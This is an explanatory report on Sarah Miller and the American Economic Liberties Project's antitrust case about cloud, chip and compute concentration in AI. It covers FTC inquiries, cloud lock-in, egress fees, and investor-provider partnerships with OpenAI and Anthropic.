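# Sarah Miller and the American Economic Liberties Project on Cloud, Chip and Compute Concentration in AI

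## Who Sarah Miller is and what Economic Liberties argues about monopoly

Sarah Miller is an American anti-monopoly advocate and former federal official. In February 2020 she founded the American Economic Liberties Project (Economic Liberties), a Washington non-profit that campaigns for stricter enforcement of antitrust law. The group argues that the largest technology companies can protect their position in artificial intelligence because they control rented computing, investment money and specialized chips that AI developers need. This argument applies to AI the general case against concentrated corporate power that Kunce, Miller and colleagues (2021) set out in *The Courage to Learn*, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT.

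### Miller's career and the FTC's inquiries

Miller advised the leadership of the Treasury Department during the Obama administration and later became deputy director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research group. In the institute's *Open Markets Congratulates American Economic Liberties Project on Its Launch*, she recalled that she first found the institute's work through a Google search for "monopolies in America". Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also worked there as director of legal policy.

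Miller ran Economic Liberties until early March 2023, according to the staff page *Our Story*. She then joined the FTC, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, as senior adviser to Khan and later became chief of staff. She returned to the group as a board member in February 2025 (*Economic Liberties Welcomes Founder Sarah Miller as a Member*, 2025), and its staff page still lists her on the board. She is also a senior adviser at Columbia University's Center for Law and the Economy, which Khan directs with the law professor Lev Menand. Miller supports the center's strategy and operations, according to Columbia Law School. The school announced the center on April 2, 2026, according to the center's *In the News* page.

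Her years at the FTC coincided with both of the agency's inquiries into the markets that supply AI.

| Date | Miller's position | FTC inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Leaves Economic Liberties for the FTC | Request for information on cloud computing, a public call for comments that nobody is obliged to answer |
| January 2024 | FTC, under Khan | Start of a 6(b) study of AI investments and partnerships, in which companies must answer the agency's questions |
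| January 2025 | FTC, under Khan | Staff report on the 6(b) study |
| February 2025 | Joins the board of Economic Liberties | |

No public document shows that Miller personally took part in either inquiry. The cloud request came out within weeks of her arrival, so work on it may well have begun before she joined. When the FTC hired her, a spokesperson told the conservative Washington Free Beacon, in *FTC Hires Anti-Musk Activist Amid Agency's Investigation of Twitter*, that she would stay out of the Twitter case "or any other investigation the FTC conducts." That assurance is weak evidence that she stayed out of the two inquiries, because the agency gave it before she became chief of staff, and neither a call for comments nor a market study is an investigation of a suspected violation.

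Between March 2023 and February 2025, Economic Liberties was commenting on the FTC, mostly with approval, while the group's founder worked there. In September 2023, after the chip designer Arm sold shares to the public, the group said in *Arm's Successful IPO Shows FTC Was Right to Block Merger With Nvidia* (2023) that events had proved the agency right. In October 2024, the American Economic Liberties Project (2024) compared the Trump and Biden records and found the Biden approach "more aggressive and focused." Because of that tie, neither judgment counts as independent confirmation. The judgments also can't be attributed to Miller, who had no position at the group when it published them.

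The ties predate her government job. Five months before Khan became FTC chair, Kunce and colleagues thanked her for reviewing drafts of their report. Several former FTC officials have since joined the group, including former commissioner Alvaro Bedoya.

Matt Stoller, the research director, usually speaks for Economic Liberties on technology. He did so even while Miller was in charge, as in *FTC's Suit to Block Nvidia-ARM Merger is Essential* (2021), when the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm. Nidhi Hegde is now executive director.

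Miller herself has said little publicly about AI, cloud computing or chips. The publications listed in her older staff biography, *Sarah Miller*, deal with monopoly in general and with Facebook and Google. Her statement on rejoining the group in 2025 was about "American democracy and monopoly power" and did not mention AI. The Columbia center's list of publications, *Our Work*, has nothing under her name. Her most relevant publication is the 2021 report she wrote with eight others, which includes cloud computing among Amazon's many businesses. The evidence does not establish that the group's later positions on AI are Miller's own, although they follow from reasoning she helped to write.

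### The argument from essential inputs

Economic Liberties released *The Courage to Learn* on January 12, 2021, while Miller was also working with President-elect Biden's transition team, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. The paper criticizes the consumer welfare standard, under which antitrust judges business conduct by its effect on consumers, in practice mostly by prices and output. Kunce and colleagues want enforcers to return to structuralism, the earlier view that a market with a few very large companies is itself a reason to expect abuse. They apply this view to farming, airlines, hospitals and many other industries. The reasoning that matters for AI recurs across these industries.

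The argument starts from dependence: if many businesses cannot operate without one supplier's product, that supplier can dictate terms to them. Kunce and colleagues describe the case of ITA, whose software let travel sites such as Hotwire and TripAdvisor compare fares across airlines. ITA had three competitors, but the Justice Department, the other federal antitrust agency, considered it dominant and thought only its system could support many of the newer search features. Google agreed to buy ITA in 2010 to build its own flight search. The travel sites now relied on a competitor for a basic tool, and Google could subsidize its flight search from its general search business. More than a dozen acquisitions among travel sites followed, which Kunce and colleagues interpret as defensive. The case is better evidence of dependence than of harm, because they report no instance in which Google refused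 a license and they name the airlines' own mergers as another cause of the pressure.

The danger grows when the supplier competes with its customers, because it can then gain from serving them badly. Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, in 2012, and a few months later it halted Kiva's other contracts to keep the robots for itself. Economists call this foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input or customers they need to compete. Kiva is a stronger example than ITA because Amazon actually cut off Kiva's customers. How much this hurt rivals is less certain. The headline of the Bloomberg article that Kunce and colleagues cite, "How Amazon Triggered a Robot Arms Race," suggests that others began building replacements.

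Favoritism can be milder than a refusal to supply. Kunce and colleagues write that merchants on Amazon's marketplace get better treatment in search results if they use Amazon's delivery service, even where another carrier would cost less.

The Justice Department has tried leaving the owner in place and forbidding such behavior. In the ITA case, Google had to honor existing licenses, keep offering the software on fair terms and build an internal "firewall" so that its own flight business could not exploit the travel sites' information. When Ticketmaster merged with the concert promoter Live Nation in 2010, the department likewise barred the new company from retaliating against venues that used another ticket seller. Kunce and colleagues think that such rules usually fail. An agency has to police decisions inside a company that profits from evading the rules, and a later administration can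 lift the rules. Because the parties settle, the courts also set no precedent.

Their numbers are about a different remedy, divestiture, in which the merging companies must sell part of the business. The economist John Kwoka found that prices rose an average of 6.7 percent after mergers with divestitures, against 7.4 percent after mergers that enforcers allowed without conditions. (FTC economists published a critical review of Kwoka's later book on mergers, and he replied.) The FTC's own review found that roughly 20 to 25 percent of the divestitures it ordered had failed to create a viable competitor. In one of the worst failures, the grocery chain Haggen, which had 18 stores, bought 146 more from Albertsons and Safeway in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy the same year. Albertsons then bought back 33 of them for about a fifth of what it had sold them for.

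These failures both help and hurt the group's case. If businesses that regulators separate from large companies often collapse, those created by a court-ordered break-up might too. A defender could answer that Haggen was a small buyer taking on another company's unwanted stores, whereas YouTube or Amazon's cloud division would start as a very large working company. That reply is fair, but it depends on a judgment about future break-ups. The merger record supports blocking a bad deal at the outset more strongly than it supports undoing one ten years later.

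Kunce and colleagues recommend merger guidelines that set strict limits on size and market share and give companies no credit for promised efficiencies. The limits would cover vertical mergers, those between a supplier and a customer, which enforcers had long treated more leniently than mergers between direct rivals. For companies that are already dominant, they propose structural separation, a rule or order that stops one company from owning both an essential service and businesses that depend on it. The FTC could, for example, forbid companies from both running a marketplace and selling on it, or from using a monopoly in one market to enter a "nascent or dependent market." They also call on Congress to break up Facebook, Google and Amazon, and suggest splitting Google's search engine from its maps, Android and YouTube. Their list of companies to break up does not include Microsoft or Nvidia,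 both central to the later debate on AI.

Kunce and colleagues also propose conduct rules against discrimination by platforms. Enforcing these rules would need the same kind of policing that they distrust in merger settlements.

The break-up program suffered a setback in court in 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta, Facebook's parent company, does not hold an illegal social media monopoly. In January 2026 the American Economic Liberties Project responded to news that the FTC would appeal.

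### The efficiency objection

Critics reply that common ownership often helps customers. A company that makes both a component and the finished product can design the two together, avoid charging a profit margin twice and pay for research at one stage out of earnings at another. Nvidia and Arm (2021) made the research argument to the British competition authority in defense of their merger. They argued that Intel and AMD earned profits at several levels of the technology and could therefore invest on a massive scale, while a company that only licensed chip designs was at a serious disadvantage. Nvidia and Arm had an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible, and it also applies to cloud providers that design chips or train models.

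A rule that gives no weight to such gains will block some mergers that would have made products better or cheaper. The law review article *Biden Antitrust* quotes the legal scholars Joshua Wright and Aurelien Portuese, who warn that presumptions based on market share "protect small firms from their more efficient rivals."

The group answers in part that the promised gains often fail to appear. Kunce and colleagues point to the airlines. In 2013 the Justice Department complained that two mergers it had allowed had reduced service, and that the major carriers had raised fares in tandem. But airline mergers join direct rivals, so they are weak evidence about deals between suppliers and customers, where the case for efficiency is strongest.

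Another part of the argument is that when judges must weigh predicted savings against predicted harm, the outcome depends on which expert's model they believe. The judge who allowed Sprint and T-Mobile to merge described the task as a choice between "competing crystal balls." The government lost its suit against AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, a vertical merger, after its own economist conceded that the deal would bring efficiencies and put the harm at 45 cents a month per consumer. Kunce and colleagues conclude that the government should have argued about power over the market instead.

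This dispute stems from a disagreement about the purpose of antitrust law. Kunce and colleagues argue that Congress meant the law to disperse private power and protect small businesses, so even real savings would not excuse a dangerous concentration. *Finding Common Ground Among Antitrust Reformers* (2022) distinguishes anti-monopolists by their opposition to concentration for reasons beyond preventing the exercise of market power. Better price data could settle some of the dispute over efficiencies, but not the disagreement about the law's purpose.

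### The layers of AI supply

The argument carries over to AI because AI products depend on a chain of suppliers. Nvidia dominates the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips used for AI. Cloud providers, the three largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, buy these chips in bulk and rent out computing power and storage from their data centers. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use this computing power, known as compute, to train and run the models behind products such as chatbots, coding tools and office software. Google operates at every level of this chain, and Amazon and Microsoft sell their own AI products while renting compute to competitors.

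Lawyers and policy researchers outside the group share some of its concern. In *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?*, Berin, Suzor and Cerione observe that a handful of companies largely control chips, cloud infrastructure and language models. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) argues that US leadership in AI depends on keeping the market open to challengers.

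Others see no need for new enforcement. Coniglio (2025) argued in *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence Trends in Innovation*, delivered in April 2025, that AI did not then justify heavier antitrust enforcement. Chilson (2025), of the Abundance Institute, called the AI ecosystem "vibrant and competitive" and saw overregulation as the bigger threat. The two sides are partly looking at different layers of the industry. Dozens of companies can compete fiercely over models and products while all buying chips and computing from the same few suppliers, and the harder question is how much power that gives those suppliers.

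## How control of cloud computing can entrench large companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about 61 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the analyst firm Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| Cloud provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Growth in cloud revenue over the year |
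|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | 39% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | 48% |
| Google | 13% | 16% | 103% |

The combined market share of the three largest cloud providers has hardly changed. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61 percent in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 63 percent in 2025. Google has gained about as much share as Amazon has lost. The market grew by 55 percent in a year, to $168 billion for the quarter. Newcomers to the rankings include SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI and has 3 percent, and Anthropic and the specialist provider CoreWeave, which have 2 percent each. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit.

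A steady total suggests entrenchment, although the shifts within it suggest rivalry. Neither shows whether existing customers could leave their provider, which depends on lock-in, meaning costs or contract terms that make switching expensive.

### How a customer becomes locked in

A new customer often starts by renting storage and processing time, which differ little from one provider to the next. Moving becomes harder once the customer adds the provider's own databases and machine-learning tools. According to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Comment Submitted in Response to the FTC's Request for Information* (2023), several Amazon tools, including the machine-learning service SageMaker, work only with Amazon's own storage. A customer that wants to leave may have to rewrite software as well as copy files. The institute, an advocacy group opposed to concentrated markets, also cites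 the British regulator Ofcom, which reported that large providers sometimes build on open technology and then alter it, which also makes it harder for customers to leave.

Opponents of new regulation accept that switching costs exist but dispute how large they are. Albrecht and Manne (2023), in *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, agree that these costs become "more real" as customers move beyond basic storage and computing. They add that many databases use a common language and open-source software, which makes leaving easier.

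Providers have also let customers bring data in for free but charged them by the gigabyte to move it out, which is known as an egress fee. In June 2023 Amazon charged 9 cents a gigabyte for the first 10 terabytes a month, after a free 100 gigabytes. The institute cites an analysis by the network company Cloudflare that put Amazon's markup over the cost of transmission at nearly 8,000 percent in the US and Europe. Cloudflare competes with Amazon in some services and had a reason to publicize the gap. Albrecht and Manne reply that the fee also recovers the cost of incoming traffic. That could justify a higher price, but hardly one about eighty times the cost of transmission.

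Even so, leaving a provider once would not necessarily ruin a large customer. At a flat rate of 9 cents per gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would cost $90,000. The fee matters more to a company that stores its data with one provider and regularly sends it to another provider's AI tools, because the company pays for each transfer.

In early 2024 Google, Amazon and Microsoft each said they would waive egress fees, the charges for moving data out of their clouds, for customers leaving for good. The waivers did not cover routine transfers by customers that use several clouds. Those charges seem to have survived, as *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, by technology policy researcher Asad Ramzanali (*Issues in Science and Technology*, Winter 2026), still lists egress fees among common practices. The 2023 prices may be out of date.

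If Microsoft's licensing terms make its business software more expensive to run on another company's cloud, a customer may choose Microsoft's cloud, Azure, even where the other company's computing is cheaper. Google accused Microsoft of this in comments to the FTC, according to Axios' *FTC wades into the cloud computing wars* (2023). A Microsoft spokesperson responded that the company had changed its terms and that more than 100 cloud providers had taken advantage of the changes.

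Google sells a competing service, so its complaint needs support from other sources. In October 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed "strategic market status" for Microsoft's business software, which would let the regulator set rules for the company's conduct. The regulator's concerns include bundling, switching costs and cloud licensing, according to The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft's business software over competition concerns* (2026). Woollacott's *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties rather than by merit* (2026) describes a survey in which US technology leaders made similar complaints. Such a survey is weaker evidence than a regulator's inquiry because it records the reasons managers give rather than what they were billed.

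### The effect of a discount for staying

Providers give discounts to customers that commit to spending a certain amount or buy several services together. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby whose members include cloud providers, told the FTC that customers can pick whichever terms suit them. Customers do have that choice at first, but the terms they accept may make it very hard for a rival to win part of their business later.

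Suppose a customer buys cloud services with a list price of $10 million and gets a 20 percent discount only if it keeps all of them with one provider, so it pays $8 million. If it moved $3 million of the work to a rival charging 10 percent below the list price, it would pay the rival $2.7 million. It would also lose the discount and pay the first provider $7 million for the rest. The total would be $9.7 million, which is $1.7 million more than it paid before.

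To win the work, the rival would have to charge no more than the $1 million the customer would save at the first provider by moving it. That is a two-thirds cut from the list price. By the institute's figures, Amazon's cloud business earned about 29 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales in 2022, so a rival with similar costs would probably lose money after such a cut.

This result depends on the discount being all or nothing. Suppose the customer had to buy only $7 million of services, at list price, to keep its 20 percent discount. It would pay $5.6 million for them, and the rival could match the original total by charging $2.4 million for the rest. The institute says real contracts require customers to reach a spending threshold, so the damage to rivals depends on how close that threshold is to the customer's total needs.

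The result also depends on some of the work being hard to move, since a rival that could take over the whole account would only have to beat $8 million. Proprietary services can make some work hard to move, and the discount then also locks in work that the customer could otherwise have moved easily.

### What regulators have done

In March 2023, the FTC asked about most of these practices in its *Solicitation for Public Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*. Ten of the 20 questions concern competition, and the other ten concern security. Staff asked how providers that operate at several layers entrench their position, whether customers can negotiate their contracts and whether providers tie services together. They also asked what it costs to switch providers and whether AI products depend on the cloud where developers build them. The FTC extended the comment deadline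 from May to June 21, 2023.

The FTC can use a request of this kind to gather complaints, but not to order a company to change anything. In November 2023 FTC staff published a summary of the comments that listed licensing terms, egress fees and minimum-spending contracts among the concerns. A year later Bloomberg reported that the agency had opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and licensing practices. The investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and its status in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

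On June 25, 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. It did so even though neither service met the law's numerical thresholds (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

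The Commission cited lock-in and high switching costs, but it also found that the two companies' AI tools and partner networks had become decisive when businesses choose a cloud, according to TMTPost's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查*. It found too that much of the market share gained from rising demand for AI stayed within the companies' own ecosystems. If this is right, controlling the cloud helps them sell AI, which in turn brings in cloud customers.

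A final designation would give the companies six months to comply. It would also allow the Commission to require unbundling and interoperability, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. The decision was still pending on December 4, 2026, when Hale (2026) wrote in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way...* that the two "could become" gatekeepers.

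### What Economic Liberties contributed

Searches for comments on the FTC's request for information on cloud computing (docket FTC-2023-0028) found filings by several allied groups but none by Economic Liberties. One may still exist, since the group could have signed a joint letter. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which shares much of Economic Liberties' outlook, filed a comment, but that is not evidence of what Economic Liberties thinks about egress fees or cloud contracts.

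In November 2025, the American Economic Liberties Project published a policy brief, *How to Rein in Big Tech's Secret Data Center Deals*. In its summary, the group argues that the data center construction boom puts new strains and costs on local communities, while its benefits to residents and taxpayers are questionable. The group objects in particular to secret agreements that shut the public out of the debate, and it proposes ways for state and local lawmakers to expose them.

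This adds a public cost to the argument about compute and points to state and local governments as a place to act. It does not explain how a cloud provider could keep out competitors. Secrecy might help a large company do that, since a smaller provider cannot ask a town for the same terms without knowing them, though the group does not draw that inference in its summary.

### Whether the market is competitive

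The institute's case rests partly on profits. Amazon's cloud business made $13.5 billion on sales of $45 billion in 2020 and $23 billion on sales of $80 billion in 2022. Its margin stayed near 30 percent while sales almost doubled, which suggests that competitors are not forcing prices down to cost. But the margin could also reflect better management or the return needed on expensive data centers.

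The institute also accuses Amazon of favoring its own products over those of companies that depend on its cloud. In 2019 Amazon launched DocumentDB, a database closely resembling MongoDB, which had been running on Amazon's cloud for two and a half years. MongoDB users paid to send data between Amazon's facilities, while DocumentDB users did not. Kunce, Miller and colleagues described the same conflict of interest in Amazon's retail marketplace. It could also arise wherever a cloud provider sells its own AI models alongside those of its customers.

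Albrecht and Manne dispute that the market is concentrated enough to cause alarm. They use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of many small companies scores close to zero. With shares from early 2023, the score is between 1,706 and 2,462, depending on how they treat the smaller providers. Both scores were below 2,500, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2010 federal merger guidelines. The agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in December 2023, which would put the upper estimate well above it. But the same method applied to the 2026 shares gives roughly 1,370, because Amazon's lead has shrunk. The index therefore does little to support the institute's case, although it covers the whole world market and does not measure lock-in.

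Albrecht and Manne's best evidence is the fall in cloud prices. Amazon charged 14 cents a month to store a gigabyte in November 2010 and 2.3 cents in May 2023. They cite a study by Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, who found that Amazon's computing prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 5 percent a year until the end of 2013 and then by 10.5 percent a year, just as Microsoft began posting its own prices online. This is good evidence that the large providers compete with each other for some business.

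The evidence of falling prices is much weaker for the computing that AI needs. Albrecht and Manne themselves quote a 2022 report which found that Amazon's prices for renting GPUs had not fallen since at least 2017. They attribute the flat prices to a shortage of chips. If they are right, the main problem for AI developers in those years was further up the supply chain, in the supply of chips, and cheaper storage did little to help them.

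Albrecht and Manne cite Dropbox, which moved off Amazon's cloud and built its own infrastructure, as evidence that customers can leave. Dropbox was a large company that mainly needed storage, one of the easiest services to replace. They also cite a survey in which 70 percent of companies using the cloud had more than one provider. Customers can therefore divide their work among providers, but a company that uses one cloud for email and another for AI may still be unable to move either.

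The two sides also disagree about what the cloud does for new AI companies. The institute argues that only the dominant providers have the computing power, money and data to develop AI models, so smaller developers must become their partners. Albrecht and Manne answer that renting lets small companies avoid buying hardware. In their example, the 2,048 GPUs that Meta used for a large language model would have cost over $20 million to buy, against about $2.4 million to rent for the training run. Today's largest models require far larger sums, but the comparison still makes sense. Renting makes it cheaper to enter the market but also creates the dependence that worries the institute. The institute was too pessimistic about new entrants, since Anthropic and xAI have joined the ten largest cloud providers, although both had exceptional access to capital.

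### What separation would fix

The institute wants the FTC to spin off Amazon's cloud business and to consider separating the layers within cloud companies. In Issues in Science and Technology, Ramzanali proposes that Congress make all three companies divest their clouds. Under this plan, no company could own both the basic computing infrastructure and the AI models and applications that run on it.

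The effect of a breakup depends on which businesses it separates. Amazon sells its AI models through its cloud division, so spinning off the entire division would end its conflict of interest with Amazon's shops and streaming services but leave the AI models inside the cloud company. Only separating the models from the cloud business would remove the cloud company's incentive to give its own models better prices, earlier access to scarce chips or a more prominent place in its menu. Splitting Azure from Microsoft's business software would similarly weaken the incentive to charge high prices for that software on other clouds.

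An independent cloud company would still want to keep its customers. It could still charge egress fees, sell proprietary databases and offer discounts for exclusivity, and its data centers would be just as hard for a newcomer to match. Separation alone would not change the supply of chips or the spending commitments that AI developers have already made, and some of the efficiencies of common ownership could be lost.

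Ramzanali suggests neutrality and portability rules for the remaining problems. Neutrality rules would require providers to serve all customers on reasonable and equal terms, and portability rules would make data transfers free. In the example above, banning the exclusive discount would help the rival more than a change of ownership would. But these rules need constant supervision, which Kunce and colleagues doubted that agencies could provide. The Chamber also argues that the FTC has no authority to regulate data portability or dictate whether software licenses are transferable, so Congress might have to act first.

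## How investments tie AI developers to cloud providers

AI developers often buy computing from companies that own part of them. Amazon and Google each own shares in Anthropic and supply it with computing, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. Economic Liberties argues that such deals give the largest technology companies much of the influence they would gain by acquiring the developers.

### The letters of December 2023

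Economic Liberties signed two joint letters on the subject before the FTC opened its study. The Tech Oversight Project (2023), Economic Liberties and nine other groups sent the first to the White House on December 4, 2023. They argued that large technology companies were extending their power over AI by buying start-ups and by taking minority stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted 73 AI start-ups that Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had bought by May 2023, and asked the administration to explore structural separation, rules against discrimination and public alternatives to the companies' services.

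Economic Liberties and 22 other groups sent the second letter on December 20 to Lina Khan at the FTC and Jonathan Kanter, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. By then OpenAI had fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft, its largest investor with a reported $13 billion, had gained a nonvoting observer seat on the board. The signers thought the seat gave Microsoft more control. They cited a 2020 statement in which two FTC commissioners warned that board observers often join confidential discussions and can see key data. They also cited the FTC's 2022 policy on unfair competition, under which the agency may object to overlapping boards at competing companies even where the main statute on such overlaps does not apply.

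The signers claimed more broadly that companies facing tougher merger enforcement "may be" buying large minority stakes to avoid scrutiny, but they offered no evidence of the companies' motives. Their acquisition figures, such as 21 AI start-ups bought by Apple since 2017, count purchases but don't measure how much competition they removed. The signers also wrote that "many of us" had sent an earlier letter on November 17, so it is unclear whether Economic Liberties signed that one.

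### The FTC study and the term "quasi-merger"

On January 25, 2024, the FTC, where Miller then worked, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over information about their partnerships. The commissioners voted 3-0 for the 6(b) study. The orders covered the agreements, the reasons for them and their practical effect on matters such as product releases and governance.

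Stoller welcomed the study the same day. He argued in the American Economic Liberties Project's *FTC Hones in on Big Tech’s Quasi-Mergers with AI Firms* (2024) that the large companies knew they couldn't buy the top AI developers and were "finding ways of exerting influence without formally calling it an acquisition."

This was a press statement, and the two December letters were advocacy. None of the three was submitted to the study as evidence. The study drew on the five companies' answers and documents and on public reporting. The timing does not show that the letters prompted the study.

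"Quasi-merger" is not a legal category. The comparison with a merger holds only if the provider has real influence over the developer, and the deal is harmful in the way a bad merger is only if that influence also weakens competition. The study produced much more evidence about influence than about harm.

### What FTC staff found

FTC staff published their findings in January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The publicly reported investments came to $24.3 billion.

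| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment linked to Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

In return, the providers received equity or profit rights and a share of revenue, reportedly including revenue from the developers' sales outside the provider's cloud. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion. Some of the companies recognized in internal documents that a provider might eventually buy its partner, although others were less receptive to the idea.

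Staff found several ways providers could influence developers. At least one agreement allowed the provider's executives to consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but a company spokesperson said it would still receive information from OpenAI. The two companies had earlier been more closely tied, with one director sitting on both boards for more than three years.

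At least one developer effectively had to keep its models on the provider's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model to its own customers first or use a much better one to draw business away from that cloud. Ordinary shareholders rarely have such a say over when and where a company sells its main product.

The providers also learned a lot about companies whose products may compete with theirs. One provider could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends. One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. In at least one partnership, engineers spent most of their time working inside the other company. A cloud provider normally knows how much computing a customer buys, but it would not usually have this kind of information or access.

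The most direct evidence of weaker competition comes from one provider, whose executives agreed that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made no sense after their investment. If a provider drops its own model because it has invested in another AI developer, customers lose a possible alternative, much as they would if the provider had bought a competitor. But at least one provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" that would help it build competitive models itself, and all three providers now develop their own.

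To protect confidential information, staff usually referred to "at least one" partnership without naming it. The published findings therefore don't show whether one provider held most of these rights or each held a few. The comparison with a merger is much stronger if one provider held most of them.

Staff made no finding that any company had broken the law. They wrote that analyzing the partnerships' effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work and would need evidence from other companies in the market. They had company documents only up to September 2024.

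### From investment to cloud revenue

The cloud commitments return much of an investment to the investor as sales, which staff called circular spending. They cite public reporting that Anthropic agreed in September 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Amazon's initial investment was also worth up to $4 billion.

By a rough calculation, if Amazon invested the full $4 billion and Anthropic spent $4 billion on its cloud, Amazon would book an average of $800 million a year in extra cloud revenue. At its cloud business's 2022 profit margin of about 29 percent, supplying the computing would cost Amazon roughly $2.8 billion, which would be its net cost for a stake priced at $4 billion. The real cost was probably higher, because staff found that some developers received discounts well beyond certain publicly advertised ones.

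At least one provider had publicly claimed that its investments and cloud contracts were separate and negotiated by different teams. Staff concluded from the documents that several of the companies may have regarded the two as linked. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. A provider also noted that its possible loss was limited because it could resell the infrastructure or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

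Circular spending still produces real revenue, because the developer receives computing it needs and may pay for some of it with money from customers or other investors. The competitive problem is that a smaller cloud provider may offer a lower price and still lose the contract because it can't also invest billions of dollars. Staff warned that restrictions in the agreements could keep competing providers from winning these large customers and therefore from growing.

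These investments could also hurt other AI developers, because a provider that owns part of one developer has a reason to serve it first when chips are scarce. That would be a form of foreclosure. Staff raised this possibility but did not report a case of it. One provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU capacity and could not sign long contracts. Its largest customers may have been taking up the capacity, but chips were in short supply everywhere, and the document does not show how much each contributed.

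### The dissent and the case for partnerships

Two of the FTC's commissioners at the time, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but dissented from its section on possible future effects. Ferguson (2025) called that section speculation in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, so he thought it could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism."

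Holyoak (2025) shared his objection in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, but still thought the report left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. She suggested that the agency might later examine whether such agreements contain terms that restrict free speech.

The dissent weakens the claim of harm more than the claim of influence. The section it disputes covers access to computing, the cost of switching providers and the possible misuse of sensitive information. The contract terms that support Stoller's word "influence" appear elsewhere in the report, and both commissioners wanted the public to see them. Ferguson also shared part of the worry. He wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the large companies' dominance, and that the FTC had to make sure those companies did not blunt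 that challenge by controlling AI innovators.

Mathews (2024), in *The FTC’s inquiry into Microsoft, Amazon, and Alphabet’s AI alliances*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the partnerships as one way to compete with companies that are "vertically integrated," meaning they own several stages of production, as Google does. A rival cloud provider can supply an independent developer with the computing and money it needs to compete with such a company. Mathews notes that if regulators forbade such deals, the large companies could do all their AI work in-house.

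This is a good argument for letting cloud providers invest, but a weaker one for the conditions they attach. OpenAI could have competed with Google using Microsoft's money even if Microsoft had allowed it to use other clouds. Nadella's point also applies poorly to Google's investment in Anthropic, because Google is itself the integrated company.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the question of control more formally. In November 2024 it concluded that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that can count as a merger under British law. In March 2025 the authority decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained actual control, so there was no new merger to investigate. The Microsoft decision comes close to Stoller's description of influence without an acquisition,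 but the Google decision suggests that his description does not fit every partnership.

### The partnerships in late 2026

FTC staff described Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but that is out of date. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. It gave up that right in October 2025, as part of a restructuring that left it with about 27 percent of OpenAI. A week later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud. But OpenAI had also agreed in October to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure, so it committed far more business to Microsoft even as it became freer to use other suppliers. The companies may have amended these terms since.

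Anthropic also buys computing from several suppliers. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, it has agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity and with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five. It also rents GPUs from SpaceX. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, puts that contract at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

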